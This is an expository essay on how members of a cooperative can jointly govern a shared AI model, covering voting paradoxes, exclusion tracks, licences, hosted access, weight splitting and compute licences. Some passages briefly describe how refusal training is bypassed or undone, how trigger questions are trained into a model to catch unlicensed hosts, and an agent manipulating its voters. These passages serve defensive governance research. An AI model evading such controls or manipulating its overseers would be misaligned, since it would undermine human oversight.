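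Reversible permissions tend to become permanent. After a year the cooperative may depend on the insurer's fees, and members who would have refused at the start may hesitate to end the contract. It helps if each permission expires unless members renew it, because supporters then need a majority each time to keep it, rather than opponents needing one to end it.

Switching off the model also doesn't undo what people have already done with it. Someone the insurer turned away in the second month may fall ill in the third. But refusing to permit a use can also do irreversible harm. If the model would have helped the outside hospital treat the most urgent patients sooner, some of them may die while C waits for a fairness test. So a high threshold for permitting triage isn't obviously the cautious choice.

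### Voting on the conditions or on the use

Members may prefer to adopt a general rule instead of arguing about every customer. Suppose A, B and C agree to permit a use only if it falls within the agreed purpose and its risk is acceptable. They then disagree about an application as follows.

| | Within the purpose? | Acceptable risk? | Permit the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
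| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member has applied the rule correctly. Yet each condition has majority support, so under the rule the cooperative should permit the use, while a majority says it should not.

Legal scholars had noticed the same problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, called it the discursive dilemma and showed that it is not limited to majority voting. They considered methods of combining judgments that work for any consistent opinions the members might hold and treat every member alike. Such a method also treats every question alike, so that the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question. List and Pettit proved that no such method can always give the group an answer to every question, avoid contradictions, and accept everything that follows from those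 answers.

So a group has to give something up. It could let a chairperson settle the contradictions, which would give one member more say than the rest, or keep talking in the hope that opinions converge. Majority voting gives consistent answers if there is an odd number of members and they can stand in one row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose own answers are consistent.

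Requiring more than two-thirds of the members to accept each statement also prevents the contradiction. In the example, the group contradicts itself by accepting three statements together: the use is within the purpose, the risk is acceptable, and the cooperative should not permit the use. A consistent member must reject at least one of them. If more than two-thirds of the members accepted each statement, fewer than a third would reject each, so there would be too few rejections for every member to have made one. However, this threshold often leaves the group without an answer, and in a group of three it requires unanimity.

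Members can vote only on whether a proposed use meets each condition and accept the decision that follows, or they can vote only on the use itself. Voting on the conditions gives the applicant a reason for the decision and makes it easier to treat the next applicant the same way. It also separates the question of risk, which evidence may help to settle, from the question of what the agreed purpose means.

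However, voting on each condition separately can produce a decision that nobody wants. List and Pettit describe three workers who agree to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose giving up the rise. But each condition has two votes in favour, so voting on the conditions would commit them to giving it up. Similarly, a cooperative that votes separately on three conditions for a use could permit it even if every member opposes it.

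Voting on conditions also gives members a reason to lie. In the cooperative's case, B believes the use falls within the purpose, but if B says it does not, that condition fails by 2 to 1 and B gets the refusal it wanted. Franz Dietrich and Christian List found in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007) that voting on conclusions is less vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. Voting on conditions is safe from it only when members care about getting the reasons right. If they care only about the outcome, the choice of method matters much less than it seems, because B and C can deny whatever condition they need to and block the use under either method. The drawback of voting on conclusions, noted in an earlier version of the paper, is that it leaves the group's judgments incomplete. A cooperative that refuses an applicant this way may have no agreed reason to give.

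When members are deciding whether to permit a risky use, it seems best to require a majority for each condition and another for the use itself. This would block the disputed application and prevent the cooperative from permitting something that everyone opposes. But it makes refusals more likely, so members may want a different rule where refusing could lead to deaths. A panel that applies a rule for the members should probably vote only on the conditions, because the members asked it to say what their rule implies, and a panellist who dislikes the answer should not get a second chance to block the use.

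### Giving each member the last word on something

Members could also divide the decisions among themselves. A would have the final say on military uses, B on insurance, and C on any use without a fairness test. This would firmly protect the principle each member cares about most, without giving any member a general veto that it could use to extract money from the others.

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) identified a limit to arrangements of this kind. His example is a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes, which a prudish man or a lewd man could read. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides for himself, the lewd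 man reads the book and the prude doesn't, even though both would prefer that the prude read it instead.

Sen proved that this conflict has no general solution. No method of collective choice can work for every possible set of preferences, give at least two people the final say on one choice each, and also respect every preference that all members share. This last requirement is a weak form of the *Pareto principle*.

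The same thing can happen to A, B and C. Suppose a permitted use is worth 1 to a member that finds it acceptable and −1.5 to a member that objects to it. If each member forbids the one use it dislikes, the cooperative permits nothing and everyone gets 0. If none of them forbids anything, the cooperative permits all three uses and each member gets 0.5. All three prefer the second outcome, but each does better by forbidding the use it dislikes, whatever the others do.

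*The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023) recounts decades of scholarly argument about Sen's result. One common reply is that people can trade their rights. A, B and C could sign a contract in which each gives up its prohibition if the others do the same. This is more practical for organisations than for the two readers, because it would be hard to check whether the prude had finished the book. The contract would not help a pacifist member whose objection outweighs the other two uses, but that member doesn't prefer permitting everything, so that version of the paradox does not arise.

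Another reply is to set aside meddlesome preferences, such as the prude's wish to keep the book from someone else. For a shared model, this would remove most of the disagreement along with the paradox, because A objects to what an army does with the model. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, List argued that a version of Sen's paradox also affects the republican idea of freedom, which holds that people are free if nobody has arbitrary power over them. He doubted that defenders of this idea could easily avoid the paradox by restricting the preferences people may have.

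In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick objected to how Sen described rights. He argued that a person's right to choose what to read settles part of what happens and leaves society to choose among the remaining possibilities, rather than ranking outcomes for society. Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* similarly objects that the paradox turns one person's choice into everyone's choice. This convincingly answers the charge of contradiction, but A, B and C still get an outcome that they all like less than another they could have had.

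Giving one member the final say is easiest to defend when the decision mostly affects that member, such as whether its own clinics use the model. A member's final say over outside customers costs the other members money, so the agreement should also set out how that member can waive it.

### A voting scheme with a delay

Onobhayedo and Oamen (2025), in *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale*, proposed a technical scheme for voting on the rules of a shared model. It is meant for thousands of people who train a model on phones and other devices and do not want to rely on a trusted coordinator. It would use a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator can rewrite it. Nobody has yet tested the design in operation.

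Votes in such systems usually concern the training itself. For example, Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya (2025) describe participants voting on whether to accept a merged update in *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*. They warn that when influence depends on financial stakes, participants with large stakes and poor data may dominate.

Onobhayedo and Oamen would divide voters into four classes. Contributors would gain votes through the reputation they earn in training, customers through what they pay, operators of the computers that merge updates through the money they stake, and outsiders through tokens. To limit the influence of large holders, the scheme uses quadratic scaling, which usually means that votes grow with the square root of a holding. If A, B and C's weights of 50, 30 and 20 were scaled this way, A's share would fall from 50% to about 41.5%, and B and C together could outvote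 it. But if A registered as two members with 25 each, its share would rise to just over 50%, enough to permit any use by itself. Quadratic voting therefore needs a reliable way to stop one organisation from posing as several.

Voting by all the stakeholders would also begin late, after 2,000 rounds of training, or about five and a half months at two hours a round. For the first 500 rounds, any three of five operators would control the rules. An elected council of nine contributors would then take over the economic rules. Once voting by all the stakeholders began, a constitutional change would need a 66% supermajority. A would then regain its veto even with quadratic scaling, since B and C have only 58.5% of the votes between them. Changes to the safety rules would need a turnout of 20%. If a simple majority of those voting were enough, people with little more than 10% of the total votes could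 lower a safety standard.

A new rule would have to wait at least five rounds, or ten hours, after being proposed before it took effect. In the final phase, the wait would be 20 rounds, or 40 hours. The permanent record of each round would identify the rules in force. Together, these measures prevent an operator from lowering the pass mark for a round after finding that a model has failed a fairness test. The delay also prevents surprise changes and gives members some time to object or leave.

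The rules in this scheme cover safety tests, privacy, admission, rewards and the merging of updates, but not permitted uses. A cooperative could add a list of permitted uses and apply the same delay to changes in it. A would then have 10 to 40 hours' notice before a new rule allowed military work. Someone training a model on a phone might be able to leave in that time, but a hospital that has to consult its lawyers and board would need weeks or months.

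A delay does not protect a minority that has lost the vote, and it cannot stop a person who already holds the weights from ignoring the rules. It can also prolong a harmful use, because a vote to withdraw permission has to wait too. The scheme allows emergency halts of up to 72 hours, but these stop new participants from joining or new models from being published, not a customer from using a model it already has. If A leaves before the military rule takes effect, it withholds only its future updates, and the weights that the ministry will use still include A's earlier ones.

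## Keeping separate versions when members cannot agree

Votes and vetoes are ways to reach a single decision, which the members may not need. If A, B and C could each keep a version of the model that suits them, or a private exception to a common rule, they would not have to settle their disagreement. Unlike a fishery, a model can be copied for almost nothing. Researchers have tried building this separation into a model's training, the rule it applies, and its structure.

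### Separate tracks for members who won't train together

Rosendal and Oprescu (2026), in *A Taxonomy and Resolution Strategy for Client-Level Disagreements in Federated Learning*, considered members of a federated project who object to one another, such as competing airlines that jointly train a model to predict engine failures. They listed several kinds of exclusion:

- A member can leave altogether.
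- It can refuse another member's updates (an inbound exclusion).
- It can keep its own updates out of another member's version (an outbound exclusion).
- It can do both, which isolates the two from each other.
- It can withhold part of its own data from everyone.

An exclusion may be permanent or expire after a set number of rounds. It may cover only future updates or past ones too.

Suppose A refuses C's updates, while B is willing to work with both. The server could average A's and B's updates for A's version, and everyone's updates for the version that B and C use. This keeps C's influence out of A's version for only one round. In the next round, B starts training from weights that C has helped to change, so B's update carries C's influence into A's version.

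Rosendal and Oprescu prevent this by running separate *tracks*, each with its own weights. At the start of a round, the server lists whose updates each member's version must leave out. It creates one track for each group of members with identical lists, then merges any tracks with the same participants. Members train separately on every track that includes them, and the server averages the results within each track. In the example, one track has A and B, and the other has all three. B trains once on each track, starting from that track's weights, so nothing from C can enter A's track. A also trains on the second track in the background, because B and C still want its contribution.

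This guarantees that an excluded member's new updates never reach that version, even indirectly. Removing the influence of the member's earlier updates is harder. Rosendal and Oprescu tested a "deep rewind", in which the server goes back to stored models and averages them again without the excluded member. Averaging again would not be enough by itself, because B's stored updates came from training on weights that C had already changed.

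The guarantee also covers only what goes into a version, not who can see it. Suppose A instead bars C from using its updates. C's own track then contains only B and C. But the published algorithm puts everyone who hasn't left the project into the general track. C therefore trains on that track in the background, which requires loading weights that include A's work. An airline that wants to hide its insights from a rival would also need the rival removed from the general track.

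The method ran correctly in 34 simulated scenarios, which used images of handwritten digits and simulated data on jet engines. Working out the tracks took the server less than a millisecond per round. Training took most of the time, and members who excluded nobody do some of the extra training. With three members and one track, each round needs three training runs, but A's objection to C raises this to five, including an extra one for B. If ten members each excluded a different colleague, every member would train nine versions per round. Rosendal and Oprescu ran everything on one computer with at most 50 simulated members and no network delays, so the time and computing power needed in a real consortium are still unknown.

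Tracks determine which members train together, and they let a member exclude other members but not particular uses. Member A could keep its updates out of member B's version, but B could still offer that version to a defence ministry.

### A common rule with exceptions that members own

Members can also share a rule while each keeps its own exceptions. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) proposes a way to do this for organisations that apply the same published rule but hold private evidence that it is wrong for some of their own cases.

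His main example is a European standard for electronic parts in spacecraft. It limits a power transistor to 80% of its rated voltage, or to a lower limit if radiation testing finds one. For one transistor rated at 90 volts, the 80% rule gives 72 volts. A NASA test with no voltage applied to the transistor's control terminal found no destructive failures up to 65 volts, but some parts failed a little above that. A company that had paid for such a test might want the shared rule to reflect the result without publishing all its records.

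O'Hare first converts the public rule into a small neural network that gives exactly the same answers. Each company's software then searches for an exception that would fit the company's records better. The exception must be *typed*, meaning the company fills in a few fields from a fixed menu, such as the part affected, when the exception applies, and how much stricter the limit should be. The software proposes an exception only if the exception corrects more of the rule's answers on the company's records than it makes wrong, by a margin that would rarely occur by chance.

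The company sends the completed fields to an acceptance body, a neutral party that works out the necessary change to the weights itself and ignores any weights the company supplies. The body checks that the change does what the fields describe and affects no decision about anyone else's parts. It then writes the change into a section of the network reserved for that exception. If the company later withdraws the exception, the body restores the section's original values. The model is then bit-for-bit identical to one that never contained the exception, though other companies will still remember what they read.

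The same structure could suit some permitted uses, though O'Hare did not test it on any. For example, members might agree to allow medical uses of the voice model, and one hospital might add that nobody may run it on recordings of its patients under 16. Exceptions in his system can only make a rule stricter, which is a sensible safeguard but means that a member cannot use one to permit something the shared rule forbids.

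The evidence that the method learns good exceptions is synthetic. O'Hare invented a screening task with three parties and drew the correct exceptions from the same menu of 127 options that the software searched. With 30 records per party, the software got 96.6% of decisions right, against 91.7% for the unchanged public rule. It did at least as well as seven alternatives, but its menu always contained the right answer, which was a considerable advantage. When one exception was correct for all three parties, the best method that pooled their records beat the software by 2.4 percentage points, so an exception that everyone needs is better placed in the common rule.

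O'Hare's test on real transistor records showed only that the edits could be written, combined and withdrawn correctly. He did the work at DreamLab AI Consulting, which he directs, and he discloses that the company is applying for public funding to develop the method and may sell services based on it. He also acknowledges the method's weaknesses, including that a plain table of exceptions kept beside the rule would make the same decisions as his network.

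### Letting the parties vote on exceptions

O'Hare's acceptance body doesn't consult the other parties because he had tried letting them vote in simulated conflicts and it went badly. Each party judged a proposed edit by its own private records.

When an edit needed only two of three votes, an edit that harmed one party passed with the support of the two it didn't affect. Two parties with opposite corrections could also take turns winning, so the shared rule kept switching between the two corrections.

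Requiring unanimity let a mistaken party block a correct change in 32 of 200 random trials in which some records contained errors. It didn't reliably keep out bad changes either. One edit passed even though it broke as many cases as it fixed, because the cases it broke were missing from one party's records.

Vetoes also leaked information. One party made nine proposals, watched how another party voted, and estimated the other's private limit at about 37; it was actually 38. In a separate test, a party declared a false value for its own exception, and nobody vetoed it because even the false value was better than no exception. That party's version then gave wrong answers for 0.65% of its own cases, which the others could not see.

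These results match what voting theory predicts, but they come from a handful of invented conflicts and can't show how often real consortia would have the same problem. They also concern mistakes about facts, where O'Hare could call one party wrong because he had written the correct answer himself. He found that the conflicts went away if a veto counted only after an independent laboratory had re-measured the disputed cases, though he points out that this was bound to work because his simulated laboratory looked up the correct answer. Re-measuring could not settle a disagreement about values, such as A opposing military use because it is pacifist.

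An acceptance body faces a similar problem. When O'Hare gave each party another party's records as a test, the software still proposed exceptions 78% of the time, and 83% of those exceptions were worse than the public rule. To catch the worse ones, the body would need a set of reliable test cases that no party had chosen. O'Hare knows of no application for which such a set exists.

### Modules that members can leave out

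The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) designed FlexOlmo, the language model with separately trained parts, so that a member's data can be cleanly removed after training. Tracks and owned exceptions don't offer a clean way to do this for a large language model. Each part of FlexOlmo is a module called an expert, which its owner trains alongside a frozen copy of the same public model. The finished model combines all the experts and uses a router to choose a few of them for each piece of text. Nobody else trains an owner's expert, so leaving it out also removes what the model learned from that owner's data.

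In *Introducing FlexOlmo*, Ai2 promises that contributors can control who can use their data and when, and can deactivate it at any time. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, said an owner could opt out "without any major damage at inference time", meaning when people run the model (Ai2, 2025).

The researchers tested this by removing the expert trained on news. *FlexOlmo* reports that the model got worse at writing news, while its performance on unrelated tasks changed little. The Decoder's *FlexOlmo enables organizations to collaboratively train LLMs without data sharing* lists multiple-choice questions, code and maths among those tasks.

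News was probably an easy case. The public model already scored 76.0 at writing news without any of the experts, and the full model scored 80.7, so there wasn't much to lose. In maths the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5. The maths expert scored 53.1 by itself, and no other expert scored above 13.6, so leaving it out would very likely make the full model much worse at maths. How much the model loses when a member leaves therefore depends on how much of its ability came from that member alone.

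Keeping the experts separable also lowers performance before anyone leaves. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across a range of tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model and 51.5 for a conventional model trained on all the same data at once with about twice the computing power. FlexOlmo kept about three-quarters of the conventional model's improvement over the public model, which seems an acceptable loss for owners who would otherwise contribute nothing. However, Ai2 assembled all the datasets itself to imitate private ones, so these tests didn't involve a real owner withdrawing over a dispute.

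For A, B and C, modules work better than tracks because the steward can switch them on and off for each customer. The steward could answer the ministry's queries without A's module and the insurer's without B's. Each member would then contribute only to uses it accepts, at least while the steward keeps the weights and honours the arrangement.

### A scoring rule for one member's own customers

Suppose the three members each run a chain of private clinics. They use the shared model to estimate each customer's risk of depression and invite those with high scores for a check-up. A wants to invite anyone with an estimated risk above 10%, because it thinks a missed illness is much worse than a wasted appointment. B prefers 20%, because telling people they may be depressed upsets them, and most of the people it told would be well. C wants to adjust the threshold so that it invites the same share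 of ill people in each demographic group.

This disagreement is about values, and more evidence might never settle it. The members don't need to settle it, because each can apply its own threshold to its own customers without any loss to the others. They can even use identical weights, since only the rule applied to the scores has to differ. A vote would be worse than separate thresholds here, because it would force at least one clinic to treat its customers by a standard it rejects, without benefiting anyone else's customers.

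Keeping separate versions settles the dispute between the members, but B's customers may still have a complaint against B. If B misses an illness in someone with a 15% risk, it won't comfort them much that A would have caught it. Customers who know about the thresholds can at least choose another clinic, if there is one nearby.

The case also depends on each customer belonging to only one clinic. O'Hare's guarantee that exceptions don't interfere depends on the same condition, because it covers exceptions for different parts, not exceptions from different companies. When two companies declared limits for the same transistor, the stricter limit applied to both. Neither company then had a separate version, and the company with the stricter limit in effect had a veto.

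### A military use

Suppose B wants to let the defence ministry use the model, and A objects. A could keep a version that it never offers to an army, withhold its future updates from B's version, or have the steward switch off A's module whenever the ministry sends a request. The ministry would still get a working model from B and C.

Whether this satisfies A depends on why it objected. If A only wants to stay out of military work, a version without its contribution gives it what it asked for. But if A objects because of what the army will do to people, having its own version that bars military use does little to help. Those people are neither members of the cooperative nor customers of its members, so they don't get to choose a version.

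A defender of separation could reply that A is entitled to control only its own contribution. If A had never joined, B and C might have trained a model together and sold it to the same ministry, and A would have had no say. This reply is strong if B and C could have done so without A. It is weaker if they relied on A's data or processors to get the project working, or if A joined because the others had agreed not to supply the model to the military.

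A's withdrawal could occasionally stop the use, because the ministry may lose interest if only A's module provides the ability it wants. But FlexOlmo's designers want the model to work nearly as well after a member opts out, and the better they succeed, the less A's departure will help the people A is worried about.

Insurance scoring falls between these cases. B can refuse to supply the insurer, but if A and C accept, the insurer may still score B's patients, and B's exception would not protect them from higher premiums.

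A good test for separation is therefore whether the consequences of each version stay with the member that chose it and the people who deal with that member. The clinics' thresholds nearly pass. The military use fails, and giving A an exception doesn't help, because the members must still choose between letting A veto the use for everyone and letting the ministry have the model through another member's version.

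## What makes a limit on use binding

For a limit to bind, somebody has to notice when a user breaks it and be able to do something about it. Suppose the cooperative forbids military use of the model, as A wants. The ban does little for A if an officer at the ministry can download the weights and run them anyway.

A member that can switch the model off can stop the ministry from using it, but doing so also stops every clinic. To stop only the ministry, the member must also be able to tell military use from medical use. Members can try to get these powers through a licence, by keeping the weights on one computer, or by ensuring that nobody has a complete copy.

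### How BigScience wrote a licence for BLOOM

BigScience, the collaboration that trained the language model BLOOM, relied on a licence to restrict the model's use. It decided to publish the weights so that researchers outside the project could study the model, but it also wanted to prevent some uses. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) describes how the project's working groups tried to do both.

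They first considered a non-commercial licence but dropped the idea because commercial applications were hard to define, and because the risk of harm often depended more on other features of a use. For example, among the cooperative's customers, such a licence would exclude the insurer but might admit the defence ministry because it sells nothing.

The groups then listed forbidden uses directly, choosing ones that contradicted the project's values or carried a particularly high risk of harm. They drew on the opinions of participants from several disciplines, scientific evidence and the draft of the European Union's AI Act. They also used BLOOM's model card, which describes the model's abilities and limits, because its writers had already worked through likely misuses. According to the RAIL Initiative, which promotes licences of this kind, two working groups were responsible for the decisions,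 one on legal and ethical questions and one on governing the model. Jernite and colleagues do not mention a vote on the list or explain how the groups settled disagreements about it.

BigScience (2022) published the *BigScience RAIL License* ("Responsible AI License") in May of that year. It lets anyone copy, change, host and distribute BLOOM for free, but only for lawful purposes and not for any use on an attached list. Clause (e), for example, forbids spreading text from the model in any context without making clear that a machine wrote it. The restrictions also cover what users do with the model's output. According to the preamble, the community does not aim to impose its values on users, though any list of forbidden uses does so to some extent.

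The copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable for users who keep to the terms. If BigScience later opposed a use that was not on the list of prohibited uses, it probably could not withdraw the permission from people who already had the model. Members who rely on a licence therefore need to identify the uses they object to before they release the model.

The restrictions also apply to derivatives, which are models made by changing BLOOM or training it further. The RAIL Initiative gives the example of a company that turns a licensed model into a commercial chatbot and must include at least the same restrictions in its own customers' terms. Some open-source software licences similarly require every modified version to carry the original terms. On paper, a ban on military use could still apply after the weights had passed through any number of owners.

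### Who could enforce the licence

The licence is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience", a group of over 1,000 people that was already winding down in its original form by June 2022. A participant who discovered a forbidden use could presumably try to act alone, but would have to pay for lawyers and might have to show a court what rights they held in the model. The RAIL Initiative advises users who want an exemption to ask the licensor for a separate licence, but it is hard to say who could grant one on behalf of all the participants.

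When someone breaks a licence, the Initiative recommends sending a friendly message first. If that fails, the licensor can ask the website hosting the model to remove it, or go to court. Asking the website is the most practical remedy because it doesn't require a judge, and anyone who spots a public version without the restrictions can report it. But this doesn't work for a copy on a private server. All of the Initiative's examples begin with somebody noticing the breach, and outsiders would see little of what an insurer did with BLOOM on its own computers.

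BigScience also reserved the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", and required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But a file of weights has no connection to the people who made it, so a user can keep running the old version. The duty to update was meant for emergencies in which a model turned out to fail badly. A later licence based on BigScience's omitted the duty after people complained that they might have to pay for every update, including ones that made the model worse.

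A licence can still limit use even when nobody checks. Hospitals and large companies have lawyers who read the terms, and many will comply because they want to keep their word or protect their reputation. The licence gives A much less protection against a user who cares about neither.

### Two objections to the licence

BigScience asked for comments in an online thread, yjernite's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. A researcher there objected to clause (e), which requires a notice that a machine wrote the text, because he works on *linguistic steganography*, which hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text. A language model can write many natural versions of a sentence, and the sender's choice among them carries the message. The technique could help people get past censors, but only if the censors don't suspect the text, so the notice would defeat the purpose. The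 researcher feared that the clause would threaten his whole field if other licences copied it. A BigScience member promised to discuss the point with the others.

The objection is a good one because the clause targets deception, and some deception protects people. BigScience could have added an exception for evading censorship, but then someone would have had to decide which governments' controls count as censorship, and the licence's users would again have disagreed about values.

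Other critics object to any list of forbidden uses. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software, which rules out restrictions on the field of use. A group analysed BLOOM for a project on defining open-source AI, and one reader of the Initiative's *Report from BLOOM working group* asked on a forum why the group had bothered, since the licence made the model proprietary. Another participant replied that the group had chosen systems whose makers called them open. The Initiative itself did not rule on the question there.

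The RAIL Initiative accepts that its licences are not open source under that definition, though it still calls them open. People who build on such a model can't release their own version under an open-source licence, and someone who combines several models may have to obey several different lists of restrictions. A cooperative can't avoid these drawbacks by drafting its licence better. Any ban on military use conflicts with the definition, so A has to choose between the ban and the open-source label.

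### Selling access and keeping the weights

The steward can instead keep the weights on its own computers. Customers send inputs over a network and get back outputs, under a *use policy* that sets out what they may do with the service. If a customer breaks the policy, the steward can cut off that customer's access within minutes. NHS England could stop Foresight so quickly because the weights had never left its environment.

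The steward also sees every request, but a request may reveal little about its purpose. An army and a supermarket would ask much the same question about how to send 40 lorries to a depot. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues discuss this problem in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025) for abilities with both good and harmful uses, such as finding flaws in software. They note that developers train models to refuse malicious requests, but that malicious users get round this by posing as legitimate ones. They suggest detecting every request for such an ability and judging it separately, or asking users for credentials, such as proof that they are certified security experts.

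Checking customers' credentials would probably help the cooperative more than studying their requests, because armies and insurers are registered organisations. The steward can find out who a customer is, ask what it wants the model for and write the answer into a contract. This works less well for an insurer that also owns clinics, and a contractor might pass on the ministry's requests under its own name.

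Hosted access makes the other members depend on the steward. If the steward wants to serve the insurer and B does not, B may never learn that the insurer has become a customer. Members could ask for a log of customers and an outside audit, but the steward alone would still control access.

*Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) describes a scheme that would let several companies host copies of a model that a community owns. Each host signs an agreement and must get a signed permission from a central platform for every query. To catch hosts that skip this step, the model's makers train it to give particular answers to thousands of secret questions. An investigator poses as a customer and asks one of these questions. If the model gives the secret answer and the host has no permission on file for that question, the host pays a penalty. Each question works only once, because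 the host then knows it and can train the model to answer differently.

Earlier methods could hide at most about 100 such questions in a model. Oh and colleagues report hiding tens of thousands, of which about 4,000 survived when they trained the model further, as a dishonest host might. This is a useful advance for catching unreported use by companies that serve the public. But an investigator can't pose as a customer of a ministry that runs the model on its own closed network. The platform also faces the steward's old problem when it grants a permission, because it receives only the query.

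Developers can train a model so that every copy refuses military work, but Oh and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the weights can easily break such training. Reuel and colleagues likewise report that a small amount of data is often enough to do this. Researchers were working on models that resist retraining, but these methods were new and their robustness was uncertain.

### Splitting the weights among the members

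If members don't want to trust a steward, they can each hold some of the model's weights, with no two members holding the same ones. Reuel and colleagues trace this idea to Miljan Martic and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018 as *model splitting*. For example, A might hold the first third of the model's layers, B the second and C the last. A would process the input and send the resulting numbers to B, which would run its layers on them and send the results to C. The model can't run if any one of them refuses.

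A member who holds one share of the weights may be able to train replacements for the rest. Martic and colleagues therefore studied how much computing this would take. Reuel and colleagues found little other work on splitting a model to share control of it, and called for more demonstrations.

Members can also split each weight, using *secure multi-party computation*. For a weight of 0.7, A could hold 2.3, B −1.9 and C 0.3. The three numbers add up to 0.7, but none of them alone reveals the weight. The members can then calculate the model's output together without reassembling the weights. With a related method, *homomorphic encryption*, a computer runs the model while it is still encrypted, and every member's key is needed to read the result. Researchers have demonstrated both methods on neural networks, mostly to protect private data. Reuel and colleagues suggest investigating whether the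 methods could be used to govern a model jointly, and cite work from 2019 to 2023 in which even the best encrypted systems ran about 100 times slower than ordinary ones.

*Trusted hardware* would be faster. Some chips have a sealed area that can prove to outsiders which program is running inside it. Members could load the weights into that area with a program that runs the model only when all of them have signed a request. Reuel and colleagues described this application as hypothetical.

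All of these methods could give A a veto over running the model, but A would learn very little from them about what it was vetoing. In the three-way split, B receives long lists of numbers from A and may not know whether they came from a patient's voice or a lorry route. Encryption makes this worse because it is designed to hide the data from the members. A could refuse a request because the ministry was behind it, but it would have to learn that from a person or a document.

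### Weights that keep changing

Keeping a model split is harder when hundreds of strangers contribute machines, as in the run that Pluralis Research organised for *Agora*. The network has many copies of each slice, and machines join and leave all the time. Someone could repeatedly join under different names, copying one slice each time, until they had collected them all.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the same company, describes a method meant to prevent this by repeatedly changing the slices so that pieces from different times don't fit together. As a simplified example, suppose one slice multiplies its input by 2 and the next multiplies the result by 3, so together they multiply by 6. The network picks a random number, say 5, multiplies the first slice by it and divides the second by it. The slices now multiply by 10 and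 0.6, which still gives 6. Next time it picks 4, and they become 40 and 0.15. Someone who copied the first slice after the first change and the second slice after the second would have 10 and 0.15, which gives 1.5 instead of 6.

In a real model, large tables of numbers called matrices take the place of these single numbers. Between two neighbouring weight matrices $V$ and $U$, the network inserts a random matrix $T$ and its inverse, which cancel out:

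$$VU = (VT)(T^{-1}U)$$

One slice then stores $VT$ and the other $T^{-1}U$, and both discard $T$.

Long and colleagues estimate how likely an attacker is to collect a matching set. Let $p$ be the attacker's share of the machines, $R$ the number of copies of the model, $S$ the number of slices and $T$ now the number of changes. For the most common type of language model, the chance is roughly

$$(T-2)(3pR)^S$$

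An attacker with 1% of the machines, facing five copies of a model split into ten slices, would have about a 0.6% chance of getting the whole model over a million changes. At one change every 30 seconds, that is almost a year. Without the changes, the same attacker could expect to have the whole model after about 20 steps.

In tests on two small language models, with half a billion and a billion weights, changing the slices 10,000 times barely affected output quality. Changing them every 30 seconds added about 3% to the running time. Long and colleagues also simulated an attack by combining mismatched slices of the larger model and training the result until it worked again. This took at least 60% of the computing needed to train the model from scratch.

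The experiments ran on single machines that simulated a network, so they don't show that the method withstands real attackers. The protection also depends on the model being expensive. If a diagnostic model costs a few thousand pounds to train, its owners' rivals will care more about the 40% they save than the 60% they still have to pay. And the estimate assumes that an attacker has a tiny share of the machines. In a cooperative of three, one member might control a third of them, and two acting together would control most.

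The method's main purpose is commercial. If nobody can take the model away, the network can charge for access and share the money among the people who trained it. Charging keeps out people who don't pay, but it doesn't limit what paying customers, who could include a defence ministry, use the model for. Long and colleagues suggest that a diverse group of participants should monitor the model and enforce use policies, but their method doesn't include a way to do this.

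### Proofs that everyone trained by the rules

Members may also want to check that everyone followed the rules during training. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) describes a system for a consortium of hospitals that have agreed on such rules but can't check compliance by inspecting each other's records, which are private. The system uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For instance, a hospital can prove that its version of the model makes few enough errors on its own patients' records without sharing them. The server that merges the hospitals' model updates proves that it used every recorded update exactly once and gave each the agreed weight.

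George and colleagues built test versions for four kinds of federated learning. For three of them, with five participants and small images, a participant took about 80 to 640 seconds to produce a proof, which anyone could check in under four seconds. Even within training, a hospital's proof covers only the data it has committed to using, which could be fake, and the server could leave an update out of the record.

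George and colleagues point out that their system makes a consortium's rules verifiable but does not determine what they are. The rules cover training and merging, so a proof cannot show how the model is used later. If the consortium gives identical weights to a clinic and an insurer, both copies come with the same valid proofs. The proofs might still help C, because a rule could require a minimum level of accuracy for each group of patients during training. C would then have to check separately whether the model was equally fair to the insurer's applicants.

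### Computing power that depends on permission

The members could also control the computing power a model needs in order to run. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose this for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In each period, the people whom an agent affects would receive a special currency and spend it for or against letting the agent run. If supporters spend the amounts $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, their side's score is

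$$S^+ = \left(\sum_i \sqrt{x_i}\right)^2$$

and opponents get a score $S^-$ in the same way. The agent may run if support reaches a minimum and beats the opposition by a set margin. Starting an agent can require a larger margin than letting it continue.

The formula favours the side with more people. In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters spend 4 each, 20 in total, and score 100, while one opponent spends 36 and scores 36. The opponent would have to spend 100 to tie, so this scheme would be hard on a single pacifist member.

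If the agent wins permission, the chips it runs on receive a signed *compute licence* that names the model, a computing budget and an end date. The chips check the licence themselves and stop when the budget or the time runs out. No amount of support can raise the budget above a ceiling based on safety tests. Hardware researchers have prototypes of some of the parts, but Chandra and colleagues have only modelled the system mathematically and have not built it. They add that whoever holds the signing key has the real authority, and they leave open how to stop an agent from manipulating the people who vote on it.

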